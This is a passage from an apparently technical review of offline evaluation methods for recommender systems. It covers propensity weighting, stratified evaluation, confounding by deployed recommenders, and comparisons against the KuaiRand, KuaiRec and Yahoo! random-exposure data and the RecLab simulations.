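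A common remedy is to replace the fixed divisor N with the sum of the weights 1/p in the log, which varies along with the estimate. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) found on simulated clicks that this made the estimates vary less but introduced a small bias.

Such adjustments don't help with items that nobody saw. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that always show the same list to the same kind of user, as large platforms often do. In its toy case, three items allow six possible orders, and the old system always shows one of them. A new system would show that order 10% of the time. An order's weight is its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. This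 is 0.1/1 = 0.1 for the order that the old system shows, but the other five require dividing by zero. They never appear in the log, so the formula leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that they would earn nothing. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimate is too low by exactly what the new system would earn from the orders that the old one never showed.

Once the platform in the two-item example shows only A, the estimate for B is likewise 0 instead of 60, however long the log grows. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) had already warned that these methods can fail catastrophically when the old system never shows some items. They suggest considering only items the old system sometimes showed, considering only new systems that stay close to the old one, or using a model to predict the missing responses.

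Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness of people's clicks instead. Even when the list is fixed, some users click on items further down. The new weight is the probability that a user clicks on an item under the new system, divided by the same probability under the old one. An item that 20% of users clicked on in the old list, and that 48% would click on in the new one, gets a weight of 2.4. This lets a shop estimate, for example, what people would buy if it reordered its list. It doesn't help with items that were never in the old list, because nobody could click on them.

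### Grouping items by exposure

Jadidinejad and colleagues wanted a method that would tolerate rough propensities. Their stratified evaluation works as follows:

1. Estimate each item's propensity from its number of ratings n, as proportional to n^((γ+1)/2). The parameter γ is fitted to each dataset and controls how steeply exposure rises with popularity. If γ were 2, an item with four times as many ratings would get eight times the propensity.
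2. Divide the items into groups, called strata, by their estimated propensity. The main analysis uses two strata, which evidently split the range of propensities in half rather than the number of items, since one of them contains only a few items.
3. Compute each model's nDCG separately in each stratum.
4. Average the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the test ratings.

The method uses the propensity estimates only to sort items into groups, so a small propensity can no longer multiply a single rating by a very large factor. On all four published example pairs, the method reversed the holdout test's order.

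| Dataset and models | Holdout | Inverse propensity | Stratified | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: BPR / WMF | 0.373 / 0.369 | 0.207 / 0.204 | 0.344 / 0.351 | No data |
| Netflix: maximum margin / plain matrix factorization | 0.269 / 0.263 | 0.246 / 0.245 | 0.239 / 0.241 | No data |
| Yahoo!: BPR / plain matrix factorization | 0.270 / 0.266 | 0.238 / 0.239 | 0.249 / 0.256 | 0.169 / 0.172 |
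| Coat: generalized matrix factorization / SVD | 0.245 / 0.244 | 0.235 / 0.237 | 0.227 / 0.230 | 0.248 / 0.264 |

(Generalized matrix factorization and SVD, short for singular value decomposition, are two more variants of matrix factorization. On Coat, neither the holdout difference nor the stratified one was statistically significant.)

Better evidence comes from Jadidinejad and colleagues' comparison of all 104 models, which used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each test's ranking matched the ranking under random exposure. With the full nDCG, tau on Yahoo! was 0.622 for holdout evaluation, 0.644 for inverse propensity and 0.710 for stratified evaluation. On Coat it was 0.202, 0.225 and 0.283 respectively. The improvement over holdout was significant on both datasets for stratified evaluation, but on neither for inverse propensity.

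| Ranking depth scored | Holdout | Inverse propensity | Stratified | Less exposed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!, top 5 | 0.599 | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.407 |
| Yahoo!, top 10 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.697 | 0.559 |
| Yahoo!, top 20 | 0.729 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.636 |
| Yahoo!, full ranking | 0.622 | 0.644 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
| Coat, top 5 | -0.040 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0.362 |
| Coat, top 10 | 0.121 | 0.165 | 0.219 | 0.418 |
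| Coat, top 20 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.450 |
| Coat, full ranking | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.283 | 0.509 |

The paper's abstract describes the gains as improvements of 14% and 40%. Stratified evaluation raises the share of model pairs ranked in the right order from about 81% to 86% on Yahoo! and from about 60% to 64% on Coat. Random ordering would get 50% on either dataset. Using more strata made little difference. With two to ten strata, tau averaged 0.706 on Yahoo! and 0.266 on Coat.

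### Why the correction works, and how far

Simply discarding the five most frequently rated items, shown in the last column of the table, sometimes worked better than stratifying. On Coat, it brought the test much closer to random exposure than stratifying did. On Yahoo!, it did slightly better than stratifying on the full ranking but much worse on short lists.

The weights in step 4 suggest a reason. In the kidney study, the pooled patients show roughly how common large stones are. In a recommender's log, the share of ratings that goes to the most exposed items depends partly on what the recommender showed. Yahoo!'s top five songs account for 8% of the ordinary test ratings but only 0.5% of the 1,000 songs. A correction meant to imitate random exposure would give them a weight of 0.5%, which is almost the same as dropping them, but stratified evaluation keeps their weight at 8%. Much of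 its benefit may therefore come from no longer pooling easy and hard hits within each user's nDCG, rather than from removing the recommender's influence. Jadidinejad and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, but they could have by weighting each stratum by its share of the catalogue.

The propensities are also guesses based only on how many ratings an item has, so a song that the radio service pushed gets the same propensity as an equally popular song that listeners sought out. That may be why inverse propensity scoring did so little here. Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute this to its variance, but the quality of the propensities matters too. When Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities using a small random sample, the corrected estimates were never worse than the uncorrected ones, even when the sample was tiny. Their propensities accounted for people being more likely to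 rate what they like, which an item's popularity can't capture.

Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, also used propensities that depend on the rating itself. They trained one model to predict which coats people would like, then scored it on random ratings and on self-selected ratings with and without correction. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a liked coat above a disliked one, was 0.791 on random ratings, 0.751 on self-selected ratings without correction, and 0.760 with either inverse propensity or stratification. Its recall, the share of liked coats it identified, was 0.221 on random ratings and 0.698 on self-selected ratings without correction. Inverse propensity reduced the latter to 0.202 and stratification to 0.234. So stratification has no clear advantage when the propensities are better. Because the experiment used only one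 model, it shows how far each score is off but not whether a test would choose the wrong model.

The random ratings are an imperfect standard as well. Each Yahoo! listener rated ten random songs out of 1,000, so a model's top five contains on average only 0.05 songs with a random rating, and agreement on short lists depends on very little data. Scoring the full ranking uses all the random ratings, but a liked song in position 500 still earns 0.11 points, so much of the score comes from positions that no listener would reach. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) makes a related objection to using recall on random items, finding that recall in a short list correlates only weakly with the recall one would measure if every item had a rating. The 1,000 songs also each had at least 500 ratings already, so the test doesn't include the obscure songs that a recommender is most likely to have neglected.

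The tests probably overstate significance, because they treat 104 models as independent when most are one of ten different-sized versions of the same algorithm. The tau values also depend on which models are compared. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace missing ratings, found strong negative correlations between ordinary nDCG tests and random-exposure tests on Coat. Jadidinejad and colleagues found weak positive correlations for most list lengths. Neither result is a good reason to trust holdout tests on Coat, but the dataset comes from 290 paid workers in a mock shop, so neither number can be assumed typical of real platforms. Yahoo! provides stronger evidence because it has real listeners and far more data, and even the uncorrected test there ordered about four in five pairs of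 models correctly.

### What the confounder is

A confounder influences both what people see and how they respond to it, as stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Jadidinejad and colleagues say that the main confounder in recommender data is the deployed model, whose characteristics they measure through the propensities. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) instead say that confounding arises when a new analysis ignores a feature that the old system used. A platform knows every feature its recommender used to choose an item, so in principle none of these confounders has to remain hidden.

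Their example follows a team over several days. Suppose the features are a visitor's country and age. The team starts by showing items at random, then personalizes by country, and a day later by both country and age. It trains each new model on the previous day's log, which causes no problem up to this point. The team then decides that age isn't worth the engineering effort and trains a model on country alone. But the recommender that produced the previous day's log used age. The people who saw a given item therefore differ in age from those who didn't, and the new model's estimate of the item's appeal includes the effect of age.

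In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell on the day this model went live. It recovered a day later because the training log then came from a system that ignored age. When two versions of a recommender ran side by side and learned from a shared log, the damage to the simpler version lasted throughout the test. Training each version on its own log removed the problem but left each with less data.

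The correct calculation is also a form of stratification. For visitors from one country, it averages an item's click rates across age groups, weighting each rate by how common that age group is in the country. Merkov and colleagues would therefore stratify by the user features the old system relied on, whereas Jadidinejad and colleagues stratify by item popularity.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that using the same propensities for all users, as Jadidinejad and colleagues do, creates this kind of hidden confounder if the old system personalized its recommendations. In their example, with numbers rounded, 40 of 100 users are fans of a niche song and always like it, while the other 60 never do. 70% of all users like a second song. The platform knows its users well, so it shows the niche song to 36 of the fans and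 only 6 of the others, and the second song to the remaining 58.

The niche song gets 36 likes from 42 showings. If an analyst sets its propensity to 0.42 for every user, the estimate is 36/0.42, or about 86 likes if all 100 users saw it, while the true number is 40. The second song's estimate is correct at 70, so the analyst picks the wrong song. With the real propensity of 0.9 for fans, the niche song's estimate would have been 36/0.9 = 40. Jeunen and London got the same kind of reversal from two million simulated records, so a lack of data isn't the cause. They also prove that the usual checks on propensities can't detect the error, because the estimated propensities exactly match the overall frequencies.

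The rival accounts describe different faults. In the two-item example, the platform showed A too often but didn't choose its viewers by taste. This distorts the number of likes but not the rate of likes per showing, so a propensity for each item is enough to correct the count. The recommender here is a confounder only in a loose sense, because it affects the response only by deciding who sees the item. In the niche-song example, the rates themselves are wrong, and a correction based only on items can't fix them. A personalizing recommender causes both faults, so Merkov and colleagues better explain what remains after a popularity correction.

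But their remedy requires the platform's internal records. They remark that the experiments by Jadidinejad and colleagues, which use standard public datasets, are hard to relate to how real systems work. Their remedy is also hard to apply to public datasets, since nobody outside Yahoo! can stratify by the features LaunchCast used. Such features would not be sufficient anyway, because the listeners decided which songs to rate and the Coat workers decided which coats to open. Their reasons influenced both which items they rated and the ratings they gave, and no system recorded those reasons. The most likely confounder, especially on Coat, is the raters' own taste.

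### Logs with a known deployed recommender

Neither dataset shows how a particular recommender affects a test, because the recommender behind Yahoo! Music is unknown and Coat may not have had one. An earlier paper by the same team, *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020), avoided this problem by using a recommender the team chose. They ran it through a log of Yahoo!'s front page, where the site had shown news articles at random. They kept a record, and used it to update the recommender, only when the recommender would have picked the article the visitor saw. The kept records form the log that this recommender would have produced, with real people's clicks.

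They then trained and tested new models on these logs, measuring nDCG for the top 20. On a purely random log, BPR scored 0.222 and WARP, a related ranking method, scored 0.240. On a log that BPR had collected, the scores were 0.852 and 0.839, and on a log that WARP had collected, they were 0.804 and 0.802. WARP led on the random log and BPR on the other two, but each difference is smaller than its margin of error, so the experiment doesn't establish a misranking. Both models scored more than three times as high on the collected logs as on the random one, a rise far beyond chance. A log that concentrates on a few articles is easier to predict, and the models also trained on the same concentrated data, so the higher scores don't mean that the models had become better at predicting taste.

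The team repeated the exercise with recommenders that explored, drawing articles at random with better chances for higher scores instead of always picking the top one. The logs then covered more articles, and the scores were less inflated. On the log that WARP had collected, both models' scores fell from about 0.80 to 0.58, still far above their scores on the random log. On the BPR log they fell only to about 0.80, and the gap between the models almost vanished. On a log collected by a popularity recommender, the gap grew from 0.002 to 0.032 in favour of BPR, although WARP had the higher score on random data. This kind of exploration therefore didn't reliably bring the comparison between the two models closer to the one under random exposure.

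## Short-video logs checked against randomly inserted and densely observed videos

Yahoo! Music and Coat are small, and their random ratings come from people who answered a survey or did a paid task. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users, has since supplied two much larger sets of reference data from people's everyday viewing. For one, the app inserted random videos into users' feeds. For the other, it showed each of 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos. Two studies from 2026 use these data to check ordinary logs. In one, averages computed from the logs were far too high but mostly in the right order. In the other, the logs ranked models in an order closer to the reverse of the correct one, though the way the dataset is built probably explains part of that result.

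### How Kuaishou collected the reference data

The random insertions come from *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022). The researchers sampled 7,583 videos, excluding spam such as advertisements, and more than 200,000 users. From 22 April to 8 May 2022, each time the recommender produced a list for one of these users, the app had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video in the list with a random draw from the 7,583. Users didn't know about this, and the probability is a trade secret. The researchers then dropped everyone who had received fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 users and 1,186,059 insertions, about 43 per user.

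The randomly inserted videos are open-loop data within a closed-loop feed, so the same people respond to inserted and recommended videos in the same weeks. The dataset doesn't record each video's position in the list or which video an inserted one replaced.

For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to build a table with an entry for every pair of user and video. They used viewing records from summer 2020 to pick users and videos that already overlapped heavily. The app then inserted the videos each user had not yet seen, which took 15 days. The finished table is 99.6% full, and the remaining gaps belong to users who had blocked certain creators. The dataset also includes an ordinary log of 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, which is 16.3% full and covers every user and video in the dense table. To separate training and test data, Gao and colleagues removed from this log every user-video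 pair in the dense table.

Choosing users and videos for overlap favours popular videos, as Gao and colleagues admit, and presumably heavy users too. They found no significant differences between their sample and the whole platform on six user features and six video features, but features such as a phone's operating system are poor indicators of taste.

### Category averages: far too high, mostly in order

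The first study, *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), checked a ranking of content categories by average engagement against KuaiRand's random insertions. It involves no recommendation model. Platforms keep such rankings on dashboards, and staff use them to decide what to acquire and promote. The study's main measure is the watch ratio, the share of a video's length that someone watches, capped at 1.

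They kept the same users and the same videos on both sides of the comparison. They also required each user's ordinary viewing to cover at least five of the 38 categories, which removed about half the users. This left 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, with 180,645 ordinary showings and 467,919 random ones. (The random showings outnumber the ordinary ones because this version of KuaiRand keeps only videos from the random pool, a sliver of what people normally watch.)

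The mean watch ratio was 0.336 under normal serving and 0.133 under random insertion, but the categories ranked in largely the same order. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.783 (it is usually larger than Kendall's tau, a similar measure). Seven of the ten categories that people watched most under random insertion were also in the top ten under normal serving, compared with two or three expected by chance.

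Zhang and colleagues separate errors in the overall level of the category averages from errors that could change the categories' ranking. The averages were off by 0.194 on average, and by 0.049 after subtracting the gap that all categories share. That shared gap accounts for about three quarters of the error and doesn't affect the ranking. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses the averages to forecast how a random viewer would respond, because the forecasts would be two and a half times too high.

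When Zhang and colleagues varied the five-category rule from one category to ten, the number of users fell from 24,457 to 3,585, but the average error stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 and the rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.80. The choice of outcome had a much larger effect on the order. The rank correlation was 0.783 with watch ratio, but only 0.441 with clicks and 0.471 with long views, a yes-or-no label based on watch time. The long-view rankings shared just five of their top ten. A dashboard built on clicks would therefore mislead its readers about the order as well as the level.

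### The same videos, watched more

Two things can raise a category's average in the ordinary log. People may watch the same videos for longer, or the recommender may show the category's better videos more often. Zhang and colleagues split the gap between these with a method that demographers use for comparing rates:

- The within-video part takes each video's difference in watch ratio between the two logs and weights it by the average of its two shares of showings.
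- The video-mix part takes each video's difference in its share of showings and weights it by the average of its two watch ratios.

In an invented category with two videos, X and Y, random insertion shows them equally often, and people watch 20% of X and 10% of Y, for a mean of 0.15. The recommender gives X 80% of the showings, and its viewers watch 40% of X and 20% of Y, for a mean of 0.36. The within-video part is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.165, and the mix part is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. They add up to 0.21, the gap between the two means.

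In the real data, the level was inflated mainly because people watched more of a given video when the recommender delivered it. This within-video effect accounted for 72.8% of the average gap, and the mix of videos the recommender favoured within each category accounted for the other 27.2%. After removing the shared gap, the remaining errors, which distort the pattern across categories, were split about evenly between the two causes (48.6% within-video and 51.4% mix).

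The same people probably watch more of the same videos because the recommender shows them videos they are likely to enjoy. In the niche-song example, 40% of all users liked the song, but 86% of those who were shown it did. Both numbers are correct, but the higher one would be misleading as a measure of the song's general appeal, for example when deciding whether to put it on the front page for all users. The higher number is the better guide to how a few more items of the same kind would do with the same recommender, at least until the fans tire of them.

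Some evidence on individual viewers fits this reading. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) took 3,000 pairs of randomly inserted KuaiRand videos. The videos in each pair were of similar length and were shown to the same user on the same day, but only one got a long view. That was the video with the higher long-view rate in the earlier ordinary feed in only 53.6% of pairs. On 1,000 of the pairs, a language model picked the correct video 53.5% of the time when given only the captions, and 59.4% when also given the user's recent viewing. A video's past long-view rate is thus a poor guide to what one person will watch, and that person's history helps a bit. This support is weak, because much of what remains unpredicted may be noise.

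Zhang and colleagues do not call the within-video part matching, but treat it as a remainder that could also include differences in position, time of day, users' state of mind and how often each user appears. Timing may also contribute, because videos on Kuaishou go out of date fast and a random video may be shown later than the recommender would have shown it. A random video also appears among others picked for that user, and probably suffers by comparison. Matching probably accounts for a good deal of the 72.8%, but KuaiRand doesn't record positions, so nobody can say how much.

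Differences in audience between categories turned out to be a minor source of error. If people who watch everything to the end saw different categories from people who swipe quickly, the averages would reflect the audience. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted each user's own average from their viewing and then added back the mean from the random log. The average error fell by 80%, to 0.039, but adding a single constant would have reduced it to 0.049 without any adjustment for users. The rank correlation rose only from 0.783 to 0.789.

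### What an April correction repaired in May

A company that inserts a few videos at random can use them to correct the averages on its dashboard. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this that a company could copy. They measured the gap between ordinary and random averages on 22–30 April, then applied the resulting correction, unchanged, to the ordinary averages of 1–8 May.

The uncorrected May averages were off by 0.185. Subtracting one overall gap reduced the error to 0.053, and subtracting a separate gap for each category reduced it to 0.025. With the category gaps subtracted, the ranking had a correlation of 0.855 with the random one and shared nine of its top ten. The category gaps were evidently stable enough to carry over for a week.

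The order of the categories improved less than the level of their averages. In another cut of the same May week, with fewer users and videos, the uncorrected correlation was already 0.803. Better averages also don't necessarily produce better decisions. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much watch ratio a team would lose by promoting the ordinary log's top ten categories instead of the true top ten. The loss was only 0.016 per category, which left little room for improvement. Adjusting for users' own averages reduced it to 0.010, but after correction for six comparisons, the improvement was compatible with zero. For a top five, one version of the adjustment lost more than the raw averages did (0.015 against 0.009).

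A frozen correction is also specific to the recommender, catalogue and audience it was fitted on. The May test covers only one adjacent week and the 12,342 users who appeared in both logs, 83% of those in the April fit. In simulations with known answers, the user adjustment barely reduced the error, from 0.0218 to 0.0214, when the distortion came from the choice of videos within a category. Inverse propensity scoring with the exact propensities did worse than the user adjustment when some videos were rarely shown.

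Keeping a correction up to date requires a steady supply of randomly shown videos. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou now permanently inserts random videos at a low rate and uses the responses to train its live recommender.

### Inflated scores for models

*ConAlign* also tested nine recommendation models on KuaiRand, scoring each on both ordinary and random showings. Their nDCG@5 was between 0.78 and 0.81 on ordinary showings, but between 0.42 and 0.57 on random ones. Plain matrix factorization, for example, fell from 0.802 to 0.500.

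Most of that fall comes from users clicking on far fewer of the random videos, not from worse predictions of what they like. nDCG tends to be higher when a user clicked on many of the test videos. AUC isn't sensitive to this, and the average per-user AUC fell only from 0.611 to 0.562, though both scores are modest.

The two tests ranked the nine models in mostly the same order. They agree on 29 of the 36 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.61, though plain matrix factorization dropped from third place to sixth. The same nine models give a tau of only 0.17 on Coat and -0.11 on Yahoo! Music. The Yahoo! figure is surprising, since Jadidinejad and colleagues had found decent agreement there. The choice of models is probably the reason, because at least five of the nine learn partly from random showings, which only the random test rewards. How often a holdout test misranks models depends on which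 ones are compared, and it seems to do worst with models designed to avoid the log's bias.

### Hiding parts of a complete table

With a complete table, researchers can hide entries by a rule they choose and see how the ranking of recommenders changes, which no ordinary log allows. Gao and colleagues did this with KuaiRec and eight conversational recommenders, which may ask about a user's interests before suggesting anything. Simulated users answered from the table.

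In the simpler version, where each conversation has one target video, hiding entries at random did not change the ranking of the eight recommenders, even with 90% of the table gone. When the surviving entries favoured popular videos, only the recommender that always recommends popular videos changed places, and it looked much better than on the full table. When they favoured well-liked videos, the recommender of well-liked videos and a more sophisticated system called EAR benefited in the same way. The results clearly show that a biased log inflates the score of the recommender that resembles its bias, with little effect on most of the others.

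In the more realistic version, however, where a conversation succeeds if the user accepts any of several videos, the order of the recommenders changed even when Gao and colleagues hid entries at random. With more of the table visible, users had more acceptable videos and said yes to more questions, so recommenders that ask many questions moved up. Sparse data can therefore change a ranking even when no recommender influenced which entries are missing.

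### Which test designs agree with dense data

Parajuli and colleagues, whose MovieLens result of 0.29 was an early warning about holdout tests, ran the same comparison on KuaiRec. They call it a study of convergent validity, the measurement-theory term for whether two ways of measuring the same thing give consistent results. The dense reference data are the 51 users' judgments for MovieLens and the nearly complete table for KuaiRec.

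Parajuli and colleagues started from 45 models in a public toolkit, including popularity, neighbourhood methods and many forms of matrix factorization. Some models learn from the size of a rating or watch ratio, while others learn only from whether an interaction happened. For the latter, they also varied the minimum rating a record needed to be included in training. This produced the 97 configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec.

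They then varied the ordinary test by changing how strong a response counts as a hit, how long a list is scored, and which items compete with the withheld ones. The competitors, or candidate set, were either all items the user hadn't seen, 1,000 of those drawn with equal probability, or 1,000 drawn in proportion to popularity. Drawing by popularity is meant to offset popularity bias, because a model gains no advantage from ranking popular items first if the competitors are popular too.

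The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of models in the ordinary test and their ranking in the dense one. For MovieLens, a rating of three stars or more counts as a hit in the ordinary test. Scores cover the top 100 recommendations for MovieLens and the top 20 for KuaiRec.

| Ordinary test | Dense list scored | All unseen items | 1,000 drawn evenly | 1,000 drawn by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
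| MovieLens | Top 10 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens | Top 100 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| KuaiRec, hit = watched twice over | Top 10 | -0.24 | -0.21 | -0.19 |
| KuaiRec, hit = watched twice over | Top 100 | -0.27 | -0.23 | -0.21 |
| KuaiRec, hit = watched 85% or more | Top 10 | -0.47 | -0.52 | -0.49 |
| KuaiRec, hit = watched 85% or more | Top 100 | -0.50 | -0.55 | -0.52 |

(The dense side counts films that users very much wanted to see and videos that users watched twice over.)

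On MovieLens, every design in the table agrees somewhat with the reference. For short lists, the candidate set hardly matters, and the three figures differ by far less than their margins of error. For long lists, ranking against all unseen items did best, at 0.43, which means agreement on about 71 pairs in 100. Parajuli and colleagues take this to mean that an ordinary test is better at finding models that put good films somewhere in a long list than models that put them at the very top. The best figures slightly overstate the agreement, since each is the highest of 27 designs.

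A design with a middling tau can still rank the best model far too low. The best model on the dense data was BiasedSVD, which factorizes the rating matrix after subtracting averages. Its nDCG was 0.323, compared with 0.242 for the best model of another type. No ordinary design ranked either of its two sizes above 22nd, so a team that shortlisted the top twenty under any of these designs would have discarded the best model. The design that agreed best with the short-list reference ranked the winning size 40th.

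### Why the KuaiRec ranking turned over

On KuaiRec, every design was negatively correlated with the reference, with correlations from -0.17 to -0.59. At -0.5, the two tests agree on only 25 of every 100 pairs, so a team would do better choosing at random. Requiring a stronger response before counting a hit helped more than any other change, but it never made the correlation positive.

Parajuli and colleagues offer some possible reasons but don't separate their effects. Models built for ratings may perform poorly on watch ratios in the ordinary test. The KuaiRec records have no usable time order, so the team withheld random interactions, whereas they split MovieLens by date. KuaiRec also has far fewer users.

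The changes in the models' rankings suggest another reason. A model called Bias, which only adds up averages and gives every user the same order of videos, came third on the dense data with an nDCG of 0.654, but 44th in the ordinary test with a score of 0.0. An average user in the ordinary log has watched about 1,750 of the 10,728 videos. Each round of the test withholds five of these, which then compete with some 9,000 videos that have no record for that user. If the model recommends an excellent video that the app never showed the user, the test counts a miss. To score at all, a model has to predict which videos the app showed, and there is no reason to expect a model that only learns how much people enjoy what they see to be good at that. In the dense data, the user has watched every video, so the test can compare every recommendation with the user's actual response.

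This is an extreme case of the confounding for which holdout tests were criticized from the start, but the way KuaiRec was built probably exaggerates it. The 1,411 reference users watched the 3,327 reference videos, but those records were removed from the ordinary log. The ordinary test therefore treats the videos as unseen by these users and penalizes a model that correctly ranks them high. This affects a fifth of the users and nearly a third of the videos, and those videos are the ones most likely to be popular. A normal platform's log is not missing records in this way. The negative correlations therefore prove that a holdout test can favor worse models, but they are a poor estimate of how misleading such tests usually are.

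Parajuli and colleagues found no test design that was best in every case, and they suggest that different goals may need different tests. On MovieLens, ranking against all unseen items with a clear cut-off for a hit tended to work best. They broadly support earlier advice against sampling candidates, but say that sampling by popularity sometimes helps for short lists. They also warn that reported differences between models may be due as much to the test design as to the models. The positive MovieLens result may be inflated, because the reference judgments cover films that existing algorithms had recommended.

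### What each kind of reference can reveal

Random insertion covers the whole pool evenly, so it measures averages well. On average, people watch 13% of a random video and 34% of a recommended one. But like the random Yahoo! ratings, it is poorly suited to checking a model's top ten for a user, because those ten will almost never include a video that the user saw at random.

Researchers usually get round this by ranking only the random videos, which changes what the score measures. If a user has 80 random videos out of 3,327, the top five of the 80 correspond to roughly the top 208 of the full catalogue. For Yahoo! Music, with ten random songs out of 1,000, the top five correspond to the top 500. *Debias Can be Unreliable* tests how much this matters on KuaiRec, where the full answer is known. Of five models, one called DNS came first by the usual recall score on a random sample and last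 on the complete table. The paper proposes ranking the whole catalogue, then calculating what share of the randomly shown videos that the user liked falls within the real top five. On KuaiRec this gave 0.0245 for DNS, close to the true 0.0237, and put it last. The method requires no additional data, but with so few random videos per user it needs many users to be precise.

With dense observation, researchers can evaluate any list directly, including its top items, and can detect a fault like the one in the Bias model's score. But the data cover only a small group of people and a set of videos, chosen because many of these people had already watched the same videos. Gao and colleagues give this popularity bias in KuaiRec as a reason for collecting KuaiRand. KuaiRec is therefore poorly suited to testing how well a recommender finds obscure videos for people with unusual tastes.

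Both datasets also record people who were already using the recommender. KuaiRand kept users active enough to receive ten random videos, and the category audit then kept those whose ordinary viewing was varied. These users saw each random video in a feed where the next video was usually better chosen, so they had presumably learned to swipe early. Their tastes had also formed partly from what the app had shown them. The random watch ratio of 0.133 therefore measures how Kuaishou's regular users treat a random video in a feed of recommended ones. People who had to find their own videos might be more patient with each one, or might want different ones, and a million random insertions into a working feed can't show which.

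## Simulations in which offline scores did predict live performance

The KuaiRec comparison shows that an ordinary offline test can rank models nearly backwards. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, however, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) found that in six simulated worlds, recommenders with better offline scores generally earned higher ratings from users once they were running. The offline data were a random sample that no deployed recommender had influenced, so the study is good evidence for offline testing on open-loop data but doesn't show whether such testing works on closed-loop data.

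### Eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds

Krauth and colleagues ran their experiments in RecLab, a simulation toolkit they released with the paper. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists RecLab among the simulators that researchers have used. Nine of the eleven recommenders are working methods, including a popularity recommender, neighbourhood methods, neural networks and several kinds of matrix factorization. The other two are low and high baselines. Random predicts ratings at random, and Oracle knows the true rating each user would give each item.

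| World | What determines a rating | Users and items |
|---|---|---|
| topics-static | The user's fixed liking for the item's topic | 1,000 and 1,700 |
| topics-dynamic | The same, but liking grows with exposure and repetition causes boredom | 1,000 and 1,700 |
| latent-static | The user's generosity, the item's general appeal, and how well their hidden traits match | 1,000 and 1,700 |
| ML-100K | The latent-static formula, with values fitted to MovieLens ratings | About 1,000 and 1,700 |
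| latent-score | Schmit and Riquelme's model, in which users partly know an item's value and choose from a list | 170 and 100 |
| beta-rank | The user model from the 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues | 170 and 100 |

In the four larger worlds, each experiment starts with ratings for 100,000 randomly drawn user-item pairs, about 6% of all possible pairs. Krauth and colleagues scored every model on these ratings by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. They used nDCG for the top 20 and RMSE (root mean squared error), which measures how far predicted ratings are from the true ones.

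In the live phase, each model recommends one item to each of 200 randomly chosen users, collects their ratings, and retrains from scratch on all the ratings gathered so far. This repeats for 500 rounds, until there are 200,000 ratings. A model's live performance is the average rating of all the items it recommended, over ten trials. The two small worlds start with 1,000 ratings and stop at 2,000.

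### Higher scores, higher ratings, up to a point

In all six worlds, models with a higher nDCG or a lower RMSE tended to earn higher ratings. Krauth and colleagues give the rank correlations only as bars in a chart, and these correlations may slightly overstate how well offline metrics predict ratings. Their scatter plots include Random and Oracle. If the correlations do too, and Random ranks last and Oracle first both offline and in ratings, the correlation would average about 0.45 even if the other nine methods were ordered at random.

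In topics-dynamic, improving nDCG beyond a certain point brought only small gains in ratings. LLORMA, a variant of matrix factorization, predicted ratings less accurately than two simpler variants, yet users rated its recommendations about as highly. A model can misjudge how much someone dislikes a bad item without making its recommendations worse, because it won't recommend that item anyway.

The topic worlds probably exaggerate this flattening. Apart from random noise, a user likes all items on a topic equally, and ratings can't exceed 5, so a model can improve little once it has found a user's favourite topics. Krauth and colleagues nevertheless suspect that real platforms are already in the flat region, since companies have been reluctant to adopt more accurate but expensive models. They think measuring new features of users and items would help more than new algorithms.

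The offline test is also much easier than the live task. Each user has about 100 ratings, so a fold withholds about 20, and the model only has to rank those 20 items. In the live phase, it has to choose from nearly 1,700. Offline scores still predicted live performance, which is encouraging, but this may depend on how regular the simulated users' tastes are.

### Models that did better or worse than their scores

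AutoRec, a neural network, had poor offline scores, and its first live recommendations were barely better than random ones. After retraining on responses to its own recommendations, it quickly caught up with the best models. In *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis that revises the study, Krauth (2022) checked whether AutoRec had simply needed more data. When AutoRec was trained on 200,000 random ratings in topics-static, its recommendations had an average rating of 3.72, significantly lower than when it had learned from its own recommendations.

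AutoRec learned better from closed-loop data than from an equally large random sample. Krauth doesn't explain why, but AutoRec's own recommendations may have given it many ratings of items that users might like, which are the ones a recommender most needs to tell apart. This result comes from a single model in a very simple simulated world, but it is evidence against the idea that training a recommender on data from its own recommendations always does harm.

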